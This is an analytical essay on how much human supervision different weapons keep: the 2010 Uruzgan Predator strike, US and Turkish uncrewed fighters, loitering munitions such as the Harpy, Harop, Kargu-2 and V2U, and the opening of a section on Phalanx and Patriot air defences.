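On 21 February 2010, about a dozen American special forces soldiers were searching the village of Khod, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, with Afghan troops. Before dawn, aircraft spotted vehicles on a road a few kilometres away. A crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada followed them for three and a half hours with a Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor. The ground commander concluded that the convoy, by then two SUVs and a pickup truck, was bringing insurgents to attack him. Two Kiowa helicopters destroyed the vehicles, which were carrying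 more than 30 civilians.

The Predator's crew didn't fire. Their job was to find out who was in the vehicles, and they had far more time to do it than most soldiers get.

#### What the investigation found

Major General Timothy McHale led the official investigation. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) lists the main failures. The Predator crew reported inaccurately and "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. Command posts in Afghanistan failed to analyse what was happening. The ground commander patiently let the situation develop for hours but did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going.

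McHale also called the crew's reporting "unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times, and found that two command posts had waited 12 hours to report likely civilian casualties. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, admonished two junior ones, and asked the Air Force to investigate the crew.

#### How so many people got it wrong

Gregory's essay uses the investigation file to trace the misjudgment almost minute by minute. At 5.36 a.m., video analysts in Florida told the crew by text message that at least one child was near an SUV. The sensor operator swore and asked where. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children but not rifles. Two minutes later he passed on a report of a "possible rifle" and "two possible children", although as far as the file shows, the analysts had not called the children "possible".

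The crew interpreted later evidence the same way. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, as devout Muslims do, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. When nobody could see weapons, the crew supposed that the men had left them in the vehicles. Around 7.30 a.m. the crew reported 21 "military-age males", no women and two possible children, and soon changed the two possible children to one adolescent. The air controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

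The convoy was also driving away. One member of McHale's team put it about 5.5 km from Khod at the first sighting and 15 km away when the helicopters struck. At 7.10 a.m. the analysts wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far away to be flanking the soldiers. Neither message reached the air controller. The analysts had no direct line to him and relied on the Predator crew to relay their messages.

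Meanwhile, a military lawyer at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar watched the same video, saw no sign of hostile intent, and advised against a strike. The headquarters arranged instead for helicopters to stop the vehicles so that troops could search them and question the passengers. The ground commander knew nothing of this. To reach him, the headquarters had to text the Predator crew in Nevada, who would radio the air controller, who would ask the commander to switch on his satellite phone.

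The headquarters apparently didn't know that the commander was about to attack, either. An officer there told investigators that he and his colleagues would have stopped the strike. The commander insisted that he had reported his intention shortly beforehand. McHale's team could not check this, because the messages available to them ended at 6.50 a.m.

The strike is strong evidence that having a human in the loop does not guarantee sound judgment. People wrongly concluded from grainy pictures and intercepted radio traffic that the convoy was hostile. No software had suggested this, so the error was not a case of automation bias. The person with the authority to order the attack relied on other people's descriptions of the video, and those who had interpreted it correctly could not reach him.

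The official summary puts much of the blame on the Predator crew, with good reason, judging by Gregory's account. But the commander and the air controller heard more than once that there might be children and still went ahead. Better observers in place of the crew might have prevented the strike, as might a telephone line from the analysts or the lawyer to the man on the ground.

#### The disputed death toll

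McHale found up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Aussie Observer's *No way to win war* (2011), a blog post about a Los Angeles Times investigation, gives an American estimate of 16 dead and a count of 23 from village elders. A later Los Angeles Times article, *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, gives a figure of at least 15. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* describes the number as still unclear and mentions 23 compensation payments. The payments don't settle the death toll, because the United States paid for the wounded as well as the dead.

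#### The case for close supervision

Senior officers told the Los Angeles Times that drones had greatly improved their ability to tell friend from foe, though the newspaper adds that video can tempt commanders to decide before they understand what they see. The Uruzgan attack partly supports both claims. The analysts were right about the children and the direction of travel, and the lawyer was right about the threat. The helicopter crew stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children, but a missile already locked onto one of the vehicles would not have stopped.

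It is hard to say how many errors close supervision prevents. A cancelled attack leaves no damage and rarely makes the news, while one that kills civilians may lead to an investigation. We therefore cannot tell from the Uruzgan case alone whether remote crews make more or fewer mistakes than other people with weapons.

The argument that supervision leaves a record is easier to test. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reproduces the official transcript of the crew's radio calls and cockpit conversation, which the Los Angeles Times had obtained under freedom of information law. The Pentagon released the investigation file the same year, and the American Civil Liberties Union hosts it in 28 parts as *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011). Because of this record, outsiders know who said what and when. McHale could also use it to recommend specific changes, such as dropping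 the term "military-age male", which he thought had come to imply hostility, and McChrystal agreed.

A record doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it quickly. According to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, the Predator's video showed women and children after the attack, but the command posts took about 12 hours to report casualties. And if software had classified the convoy, even a complete log of its output might have been much less useful for explaining what happened than the crew's conversation is.

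### Fighters that fly themselves

The US Air Force calls its uncrewed fighters Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury, are jets meant to carry missiles and sensors alongside crewed fighters. They first flew in August and October 2025. The Air Force awarded both companies production contracts in June 2026.

The first task of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft is air-to-air combat, according to FlightGlobal's *USAF begins weapons integration on Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototype*. Later versions are to add ground attack and electronic warfare. Air combat can leave human supervisors much less time to decide than a Reaper crew has when watching a road for hours, because two jets flying towards each other at 900 km/h each close a 50 km gap in 100 seconds.

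The YFQ-44A was flying with dummy missiles in February 2026, and in July it became the first of the two aircraft to fire a missile. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* that the aircraft launched an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target", one that existed only as data. The YFQ-42A launched an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay in November, also at a digital target, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026).

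Both aircraft have therefore shown that they can fire on command. The target was digital, so there was nothing in the air to misidentify, and the shots provide little evidence about whether the sensors and software could tell an enemy fighter from an airliner.

#### Who gives the order to fire

A human supervisor on the ground gave the fire command in the July test, according to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*. Anduril's software had already found the target, locked on and calculated an intercept course, and it released the missile after the command. General Atomics' own announcement of the November test, *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026), leaves out who gave the order.

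DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), the Air Force's official statement on the July shot, promises that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons". Under that promise, only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, and the operator keeps command of the aircraft at all times.

In the same statement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's major weapons programmes, says the tests confirm that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". His remark is consistent with the promise if the pilot picks out one enemy aircraft and the software only times and launches the shot. The two are much harder to reconcile if the pilot may tell the software to attack anything that enters a block of airspace in the next ten minutes without sending a friendly identification signal.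 A human would have authorised both attacks, but in the second the software would choose the target. The Air Force has not said how broad the parameters may be.

New Atlas says a human gives the command to fire because standard American protocol forbids autonomous weapons release. The Pentagon's directive contains no such ban. The Air Force itself promised that a human would give the command, and it could change that policy, although a mode that selected its own targets would probably have to pass the senior review.

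The promise will also be hard to keep in the kind of war these aircraft are meant for. The insurgents in Afghanistan could do little about a Reaper's satellite link, but a modern air force would try to jam any connection it could find. If an operator must keep command at all times, an uncrewed fighter that loses contact should stop fighting, and the crewed jet beside it loses its extra missiles just when it may need them. A short-range link between nearby aircraft is harder to jam than a satellite signal, but commanders will still be tempted to let the aircraft finish a task they approved before the link failed. The Air Force hasn't published what the aircraft will do when it loses contact.

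### Turkey's Kızılelma

On 29 November 2025, the Kızılelma, an uncrewed jet from the Turkish drone maker Baykar, hit a flying target beyond visual range (Yaylali, 2025, *Turkey’s Kızılelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup*). The American aircraft have not done this, and Baykar says no uncrewed fighter had done so before. The Kızılelma used its own radar to locate the target, a jet-powered aircraft off the Black Sea coast, for the missile.

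*Türkiye's Bayraktar KIZILELMA hits target in 1st live-fire test with JET-230 missile* (Kabakcı, 2026) reports that the aircraft hit a target over the sea from more than 120 km away in a test on 11 July 2026. *Baykar’s Kizilelma unmanned stealth drone scores direct hits in internal weapons bay* (Yıldırım, 2026) reports that later that month it hit its target with guided bombs released from its internal bay. Both accounts come from Baykar, which sells the aircraft and has an interest in publicising hits.

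| Test | Weapon and target | Who gave the order to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Kızılelma, November 2025 | Air-to-air missile; hit a jet-powered target aircraft | Not stated |
| Kızılelma, 11 July 2026 | Supersonic missile; hit a target over the sea | Not stated; Baykar's chairman led the test |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Inert air-to-air missile; digital target | A supervisor on the ground, according to New Atlas |
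| Kızılelma, late July 2026 | Guided bombs from the internal bay; hit the target | Not stated |
| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | Air-to-air missile from the internal bay; digital target | Not stated; Air Force policy requires a human operator |

The Turkish test of November 2025 used a real target, so it was a better trial of the radar and the missile than either American shot. It reveals no more about human supervision, because people had put the target there and had presumably cleared the area of everything else. A hit was therefore the right result whether a person or a machine chose the target. Baykar's accounts of the tests give no rule on human approval comparable to the American one, but that does not mean the aircraft fired on its own.

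### One pilot, several aircraft

The Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready uncrewed fighters by 2032 and eventually 1,000 (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* describes a plan to pair 1,000 of them with 500 crewed fighters, or two for each. A single Reaper has a crew of two, whereas under this plan one person would supervise two uncrewed aircraft while also flying a fighter.

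The pilot's work would also change from flying to supervising. A Reaper pilot flies the aircraft along a route and handles the radio, while the sensor operator watches one scene. A fighter pilot in charge of two uncrewed jets would assign tasks, such as patrolling an area or approaching a suspicious contact, and then wait for reports. The Air Force forecast this change in 2009.

The tests so far have been modest. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, an older General Atomics jet that stands in for the new aircraft, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. New Atlas, which dates what seems to be the same flight to 19 November, calls the arrangement "on the loop". A General Atomics vice-president has admitted that it is very hard to use a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. In a second test, in February 2026,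 the control software ran on the F-22 itself.

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A for the first time. The pilot gave broad orders, and the aircraft's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Only one uncrewed aircraft took part, and the Air Force did not disclose what it did, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

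In each of these flights, one pilot directed one aircraft. The flights show that the radios and software work and that a pilot can give orders from a single-seat cockpit. No public evidence yet shows that the same pilot can manage two or more aircraft in a fight. Baykar's software kept two Kızılelmas in close formation in December 2025, but that is a different problem from supervising their attacks. The Tomahawk experiments are somewhat encouraging because people supervised eight missiles at once, but the participants sat at desks and had no aircraft of their own to fly. According to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, both American designs were due to take part in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December 2026 to show how they work with the Air Force's existing aircraft.

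Supporters can reasonably answer that fighter pilots have always led other aircraft, giving human wingmen short orders without steering their jets. If the software flies well, two uncrewed wingmen may take little more attention than two human ones. The most important difference for supervision is that a human wingman who thinks the target looks like an airliner can say so without having been programmed to.

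A fighter pilot directing such aircraft would also be in much the same position as the ground commander at Khod, who had to decide whether to attack vehicles he couldn't see, based on descriptions from people who had already made up their minds. The pilot may have to decide whether to attack a distant aircraft based on a symbol on a screen, and the software that assigned the symbol may have discarded data that didn't fit it. A useful test would put an unexpected civilian aircraft among the targets and count how often pilots approved an attack on it, first while directing one uncrewed jet and then while directing several.

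### The five questions

The Reaper's answers assume a laser-guided missile. It can also carry satellite-guided bombs, for which the last decision normally comes at release.

| Question | Reaper | YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A | Kızılelma |
|---|---|---|---|
| How narrowly does a human define the target? | One vehicle, building or person that the crew can see | Not publicly clear; possibly one aircraft, possibly anything within the pilot's "parameters" | One prepared target in tests; rules for combat not public |
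| When is the last human decision? | Seconds before impact, while the crew can still move the laser | At the fire command, as far as the Air Force has said | Not public |
| Can anyone stop the attack? | Yes, until the last few seconds, if the link works | Yes, before launch and with a working link; not publicly clear afterwards | Not public |
| For how long, and over what area, does it act alone? | It follows a set route if it loses contact, but starts no attack | It flies itself for much of a mission and can close on a target before anyone approves the shot | It can fly in formation by itself; its freedom to search for targets is not public |
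| What makes it stop by itself? | A lost link prevents a new attack | Under Air Force policy, the lack of a fire command; its behaviour on lost link is not public | Not public |

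## Loitering munitions: the Harpy and the drones of the war in Ukraine

A loitering munition circles until it has a target, then destroys itself by diving into it, unlike a Reaper, which flies home after an attack. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, does this without an operator and attacks only radars. Most newer models send video to a person who picks the target. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the operator's connection shortly before impact, and both armies have installed software on board that can finish the attack. This weakens supervision more if the software finds a target by itself than if it only follows one the pilot has marked.

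### How the Harpy attacks a radar

An air defence radar has to transmit to detect aircraft, which gives away its position. A missile can home in on the signal, but the radar's crew can often save themselves by switching off until the missile has gone past. Israel had great success against air defences in its 1982 war in Lebanon, using such missiles together with decoy drones, and SIPRI traces the Harpy to that experience. The Harpy can circle for hours, so it can outwait a crew that has switched off its radar.

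Before launching a Harpy, people choose the area it will search and the kinds of radar signal that count as a target. Types of radar are fairly easy to tell apart because they send out pulses at particular frequencies and intervals. The Harpy launches from a canister on a truck or ship, flies to the area and turns on its seeker. When the seeker picks up a matching signal, the weapon dives on the source. SIPRI also describes preset rules that rank several targets, or send the weapon to a second choice if it can't find the first.

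No human approves a Harpy's dive onto a radar. *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure from its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". The company's website adds that crews can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location", which IAI presents as flexibility. A Harpy's crew may know only that the enemy probably has radars somewhere in the area, whereas the crew of an early anti-ship Tomahawk had one ship in mind.

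Published descriptions of the basic Harpy mention no way for its crew to call off an attack, although IAI has developed a data link for choosing targets remotely. According to Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, the Harpy breaks off its attack and goes back to circling if the target radar shuts down, so the enemy can interrupt an attack more easily than the crew can.

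The narrow target profile gives civilians some protection, because few civilian objects transmit like an air defence radar, and houses, cars and people don't transmit at all. But the seeker can't detect what is next to the antenna, so the Harpy dives on a mobile radar parked beside a block of flats just as it would on one in a desert. The people who choose the search area have to allow for this risk before launch, when the radar may be somewhere else.

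Watts and Bode give the Harpy a range of 200 km and an endurance of nine hours. SIPRI lists the nine-hour endurance for a newer version, the Harpy NG, so the original may not fly as long.

### Why the Harop has an operator

The Harop, which IAI unveiled in 2009, is based on the Harpy but is larger and carries a camera. A satellite link lets an operator select targets throughout the flight, which can last six hours according to FlightGlobal and nine according to Watts and Bode. The Harop flies to a holding area by itself. The operator then directs it towards a target area, picks a target on the video and orders the attack. The weapon tracks the target and dives at it. SIPRI reports that the operator can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact, and either send the weapon back to circling or make it destroy itself.

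Another IAI brochure, *HAROP* (2025), gives a reason for this arrangement when it advertises "man-in-the-loop attack, avoiding collateral damage", and an older IAI statement gives the same reason for the abort command. Human control is a selling point as well as a safeguard, but the stated reason is probably true, if incomplete.

I think the wider range of targets explains more. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* notes that the first models attacked one kind of defensive installation by themselves, while later ones took over jobs from crewed aircraft and artillery. A camera can show tanks and trucks, which don't transmit like a radar, but a picture of a truck is far harder for software to interpret than a radar pulse. The same truck may also carry shells or vegetables. A person had to tell the difference, and the satellite link let them do so from a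 distance.

The Harop's maker may also have included an operator to appeal to foreign customers. In the early 1990s Germany, Britain and the United States all started work on loitering weapons that would attack without an operator, and all three later cancelled them. SIPRI mentions technical trouble, cost and unease about leaving targeting to a machine. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

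The Harop lets an operator supervise each attack more closely than the Harpy does, but it also puts more kinds of people at risk because it can attack targets that have no radar, such as a bus. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used the Harop against six Armenian targets in and around Nagorno-Karabakh, including a bus full of volunteers. An Armenian defence spokesman said that seven of them died. According to SIPRI, Azerbaijan's forces reportedly used the mode with a human in the loop, so somebody presumably saw the bus on a screen and chose to attack it.

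The Harop can probably also attack without its operator. SIPRI lists it among four weapons in service in 2017 that could find and attack targets on their own, though its users seemed to use this mode only against air defences. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan reportedly converted old Antonov biplanes to remote control and flew them at Armenian positions as bait. When Armenian radars switched on to track the biplanes, Harops dived on the radars. Bode and Watts (2023) recount the episode in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* but do not make clear whether an operator approved each dive.

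IAI has not moved steadily towards more human control. Its Mini Harpy, unveiled in 2019, has a radar seeker and a camera. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* quotes the company as saying that operators keep "control up to the last moment". On its website, IAI offers either a man in the loop or fully autonomous operation "as an option". IAI's current brochure, *MINI HARPY* (2025), goes furthest, promising automatic search and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types".

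Watts and Bode cite a trade report that would reconcile most of this. According to the report, the Mini Harpy attacks by itself only when it uses the radar seeker, and a person guides it when it uses the camera. The division makes sense because it gives the machine the easy recognition problem and the person the hard one. But the brochure doesn't mention this limit, and a buyer might not respect it.

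### A catalogue of 24 weapons

The Harpy and its relatives are a small part of the market for loitering munitions. Tom Watts of Royal Holloway, University of London, and Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark compiled public information on 24 of these weapons from companies in ten states. Eight are Israeli and four are American. They describe each weapon's range, warhead, users and history, and report separately on autonomous flight, autonomous attack and human control over targeting. Three of the weapons are mainly for attacking radars, eight for attacking armoured vehicles, and 13 for attacking people and unarmoured vehicles.

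All 24 drones seem to have some automatic navigation, so nobody has to steer them by hand the whole way. Makers advertise most of them as having a human in the loop, and most have an abort function. But at least eight are advertised or described as having software that recognises targets or objects. These include the Turkish Kargu-2, the Russian KUB and both models of the American Switchblade. Fourteen of the 24 can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people.

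In the report that accompanies the catalogue, Bode and Watts argue from this that automation has already made human control over particular attacks worse, and that such control may become "more nominal than meaningful". An operator may still press the button, but relies on what the software has found and labelled. They want a treaty that would keep direct human assessment of each target, limit how long and over what area such weapons may operate, and ban those that target people. In a shorter piece for the Red Cross's law blog (Bode and Watts, 2023), they describe loitering munitions as a problematic precedent for human control.

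The catalogue supports part of this argument by showing that many weapons have, or are said to have, the components for choosing targets alone. It can't show how soldiers use them, as both researchers acknowledge. They neither watched tests nor handled the weapons, and they don't know the rules under which armies operate them. Whether control has become worse also depends on what the weapons are compared with. An artillery crew usually can't see what it is firing at and can't recall a shell, so a soldier who swaps a mortar for a Switchblade gains a view of the target and a chance to abort. But that soldier has much less control than a Reaper crew, which has more staff and hours of video.

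Watts and Bode did not choose the 24 weapons at random. They picked leading producers, newer producers and weapons with a combat record, and included some weapons that never entered service, such as the British Fire Shadow and the South Korean Devil Killer. The figure of one third therefore applies only to this list. It doesn't measure what share of the world's loitering munitions can recognise a target, let alone what share of attacks depend on that ability.

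Most of the information comes from what makers publish, and they have reasons to slant it. A House of Lords committee heard that companies play up autonomy in their marketing and play it down when bodies such as the United Nations take an interest. The terms are ambiguous even when nobody intends to mislead. Elbit, an Israeli company, calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and in the same sentence says that it strikes targets designated by an operator. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist quoted by Bode and Watts, says that the autonomy in such products often amounts to flight corrections on the way to a target that a person has identified. Gaps in the record also lead to contradictions. The catalogue lists a camera on the Chien Hsiang, a Taiwanese weapon much like the Harpy, but according to the accompanying report it has none.

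### How jamming breaks the link

The typical small attack drone in Ukraine depends on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back to the pilot's goggles or screen. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise is strong enough, the receiver can't pick out the signal.

Jamming tends to get worse as the drone closes in, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot is 10 km from a tank carrying a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. Halfway to the tank, the drone receives both signals equally strongly. When the drone is 500 metres from the tank, it is 9.5 km from the pilot, 19 times as far as from the jammer, so the noise is 19 × 19 = 361 times as strong as the commands. Better antennas and rapid changes of frequency shift these numbers a great deal, but the link is still weakest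 near the target, when the pilot most needs it.

A drone that dives towards a trench or a street may also lose contact with its operator when it drops behind trees or buildings, even if nobody is jamming it.

Both armies change frequencies and put relays in the air to carry the signal over obstacles. They also fly drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable, which, like the Mark 48's guidance wire, keeps a human in control for as long as it holds. But the cable adds weight and can snag or break. The remaining option is to let the drone complete the attack after the link is lost.

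A drone flying at 100 km/h that loses its link 500 metres from its target needs about 18 more seconds to reach it. A truck doing 50 km/h covers 250 metres in that time, so a drone that flew to where the pilot last saw the truck would usually miss. To follow the truck without the pilot, the drone needs software that can track the truck in its camera image.

The Harpy's catalogue endurance of nine hours is 1,800 times as long as those 18 seconds, though the Harpy spends some of that time flying to the search area. If its endurance is really six hours, the ratio is still 1,200. More importantly, a person has just looked at the small drone's target when the 18 seconds begin, while the Harpy sets out without a target.

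The Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that Russia launches in large numbers at Ukrainian cities and power stations, needs neither a pilot's link nor a tracker. Bode and Watts left it out of their catalogue, partly because it may not be a loitering munition. Analysts they cite say it flies to coordinates that its crew enters beforehand and can't hit a moving target. Human supervision of the basic Shahed is therefore closer to that of an early land-attack Tomahawk.

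### Following a target and finding one

In the simplest kind of onboard guidance, the pilot sees a vehicle on the screen and marks it. The software stores that patch of the picture, looks for the closest match in the next frame, and steers the drone to keep the match in the middle. It repeats this many times a second. The software follows whatever the pilot marked and doesn't need to recognise it as a vehicle.

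The American company AeroVironment advertises that its Switchblade drone follows a target, even a moving one, once somebody designates it. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the larger Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, but operators otherwise flew the drone until its final dive. The Polish company WB Group advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" for its Warmate, which also means following a selected target by video.

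A drone that finds its own target needs a target profile, usually learned from many pictures of, say, tanks and artillery, and a rule for how closely an object must match it. If several objects qualify, the software needs another rule to choose between them. A person has approved the profile and the rules, but no one has looked at the particular vehicle the software selects.

How often such a drone selects the wrong target depends on where it searches as well as on how good its software is. Suppose the software recognises 90 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes only one per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. In an area with two military and 200 civilian vehicles, it will on average select 1.8 military vehicles and two civilian ones, so more than half of the vehicles it would attack are civilian. Over a stretch of front that civilians have left, the same software would make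 almost no such mistakes. A drone that follows a target marked by its pilot avoids this problem, provided that the pilot marked the right thing.

A drone that follows a target marked by its pilot can also end up finding a target itself. If a marked tank drives into smoke, the software may accidentally start following something else that looks similar. A designer might also program the drone to look for another tank when it loses the first, perhaps to avoid wasting the drone. The machine would then choose the replacement, although the pilot chose the original target. Under the American directive, a drone that only follows marked targets is semi-autonomous. One that can look for a replacement seems to fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, unless the pilot had selected the whole group of tanks.

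All of these attacks look much the same to an outside observer, so it is hard to settle the three best-known claims that a drone itself selected the people it attacked.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor drone made by the Turkish company STM. It weighs 7 kg and can fly for about 30 minutes. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used drones a year earlier against the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. One paragraph in the report of more than 500 pages mentions "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel wrote that these were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

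The panel's paragraph establishes much less than newspapers and broadcasters did when they presented this as perhaps the first time a machine had hunted people on its own. Bode and Watts point out that the panel did not state which mode the Kargu-2 was in or whether it hit anybody. The panel wrote that the troops came under fire from "unmanned combat aerial vehicles *or*" the autonomous weapons, without specifying which of them did what. A drone that follows a marked target doesn't need a connection in the last seconds of its flight either. Only the panel's next phrase, which describes the weapon as able to "fire, forget and find", suggests that software chose the target.

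STM's chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, denied this in June 2021, saying that the drone can't select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". A spokesperson called the UN's information speculative and unverified. Before the controversy, however, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and a video from 2018 seemed to show the drone detecting a parked pickup truck and then hitting it. After the UN report, STM dropped the word "autonomous" from its description of the drone and wrote that the operator performs the whole strike.

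Bode and Watts think STM changed its description of the Kargu-2 rather than the drone itself, which is the most natural explanation of the timing. But the older advertising doesn't prove the UN's case. The same 2018 video describes "fire and forget" as entering the target's coordinates, which would mean a person had chosen the place. However, Güleryüz acknowledged in his denial that the software can tell people, animals and vehicles apart. The Kargu-2 may therefore have been able to find targets, and STM had a commercial interest first in saying so and then in denying it. Who or what selected the targets in Libya is undocumented.

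### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a stronger candidate for a weapon that attacks without human supervision. According to Just Security, Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence calls it an autonomous loitering munition. Its sensors and software let it operate where jamming has made radio control impossible. It can reportedly detect, select and attack a target with no operator involved at any stage.

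If that is right, the V2U is far more autonomous than a drone that flies itself for 18 seconds after losing its pilot near the end of its flight. It would set out without a chosen target, as the Harpy does, but it would search with a camera, so it would have to solve the recognition problem that led IAI to give the Harop an operator.

The evidence comes from Ukraine, which has reasons to warn its soldiers and to alarm its allies, but it is still useful because Ukraine can examine the drones that crash on its territory. Wreckage can show what kind of computer and camera a drone carried, whether it had a radio, and perhaps what was in its memory. It is much less likely to show what happened on a given flight. For example, a drone that could search for any vehicle might have gone to a place where a scout had just reported one.

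Just Security uses the V2U as proof that autonomous weapons "are not theoretical". That seems fair as evidence that the capability exists, although the Harpy would have shown this just as well. But the article describes no particular attack in which the V2U's software selected the target. On the public record as Just Security presents it, a warring party says the software can select targets, and it may have done so.

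### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small four-rotor drones, in an operation it called Spiderweb. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. Each drone had software that could correct its course after losing the signal, identify and rank targets, and set off its charge on impact.

These statements fit together if an operator chose a row of parked aircraft and the software, when the link failed, picked out one of them. Under the American directive, this would probably make the drones semi-autonomous, because the operator had selected a specific group. Parked aircraft are about the best targets for this arrangement. They don't scatter as a column of tanks would, so little could change between the operator's choice and the explosion. They also look unlike anything else on an airfield, and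 few civilians are likely to be standing among them.

It is unclear how often the software chose which aircraft to attack, and Just Security doesn't give the proportion. Pilots may have flown most of the drones all the way if the links held; otherwise, with early link failures, the software may have picked the individual aircraft in many of the attacks. Just Security is also a secondary source, and Ukraine has good reason to present the operation as skilful. Still, this is the only one of the three cases in which a published account states explicitly that people selected the targets, at least as groups.

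### How common it is, and how well it works

None of these sources gives the percentage of drones that select their own targets. The most recent, a 2026 article in Just Security, names one drone in the war, the V2U, that reportedly selects its own targets from start to finish. It doesn't give the number of V2Us Russia has launched, or how many hit something or hit the wrong thing. Its other examples from the past few years, the Switchblade 600 and the drones of Spiderweb, combine a person's choice with software that can complete the attack. The 2023 catalogue reports recognition software on about a third of the weapons it lists, but references to artificial intelligence for only two, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3.

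This evidence is thin but consistent. Onboard guidance that follows a human's choice of target is well documented, sold openly and useful to any army that faces jamming. Claims that a drone selects its own targets are rarer and rely on an enemy's statements or a sales brochure. They may be rare because armies seldom use such drones, or because an army that had them might keep quiet and the people it attacked would find it hard to prove that a drone had chosen its own target.

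Just Security knows of no report that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon. It interprets the Pentagon's directive to mean that none has been authorised, though the Pentagon has not said so directly.

The reported success of guided drones is also little evidence of how well they select targets. If a pilot marks a tank and the drone hits it, that shows only that the software can follow a tank. Judging a drone that finds its own targets would require knowing what else was in the area and what the software ignored. An army can count hits from video, but its statistics don't include the civilian car that a drone nearly chose. A fair test would roughly resemble the front in Ukraine, with cars, ambulances, decoys and wrecked tanks scattered among the real targets.

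Letting the software finish the attack is arguably safer. A drone that loses contact with its pilot at 100 km/h still carries explosives and will come down somewhere. It is likely to do less harm if software keeps it on the pilot's target than if it flies on blindly. This argument is convincing when the drone flies alone for 18 seconds toward a tank the pilot has marked. It becomes weaker the longer the drone flies alone, and it doesn't apply to a drone that takes off without a target, because nobody has chosen what it should attack.

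### The five questions

The answers for the small drone assume that its software only follows what the pilot has marked. The answers for the V2U are based on the Ukrainian account.

| Question | Harpy | Harop with its operator | Small drone that follows a marked target | V2U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How narrowly does a human define the target? | Certain radar signals in a chosen area | One object that the operator sees on video | One object that the pilot sees on video | Unknown; perhaps a class of target |
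| When is the last human decision? | At launch | Seconds before impact, while the link works | Seconds before impact, or when the link fails | Possibly at launch |
| Can anyone stop the attack? | Its crew apparently can't; the enemy can interrupt it by switching off the radar | Yes, until the last few seconds | Yes, while the link works | Apparently not once it is out of contact |
| For how long, and over what area, does it act alone? | Up to about nine hours, with a range of 200 km | It flies to its holding area alone; after the order to attack, only for the dive | About 18 seconds if the link fails 500 metres out | Not reliably known |
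| What makes it stop by itself? | Lack of fuel, or a radar that goes silent | Lack of fuel; its behaviour on lost link is not clear | A flat battery, or possibly losing sight of the target | Unknown |

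## Defensive guns and missiles: Phalanx and Patriot

Unlike loitering munitions, which search for targets, defensive weapons such as Phalanx and Patriot fire at things that fly towards them. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since 1980 to stop missiles that get past their other defences. Patriot is a ground-based American missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles much further away. Both can fire without a person approving the shot. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems, and that 63 had deployed more than one type.

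### How much time a ship has

The curve of the Earth hides a sea-skimming missile from radar until the missile is fairly close to its target. Engineers estimate the maximum detection distance in kilometres as 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar waves around the curve. For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile flying at 5 metres, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km.

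A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and one flying at 850 metres a second takes about 32. Mounting the radar twice as high would add only about 25 seconds against the slower missile and 9 against the faster one. A radar aircraft can detect missiles from much further away, if one is in the air and its radar works.

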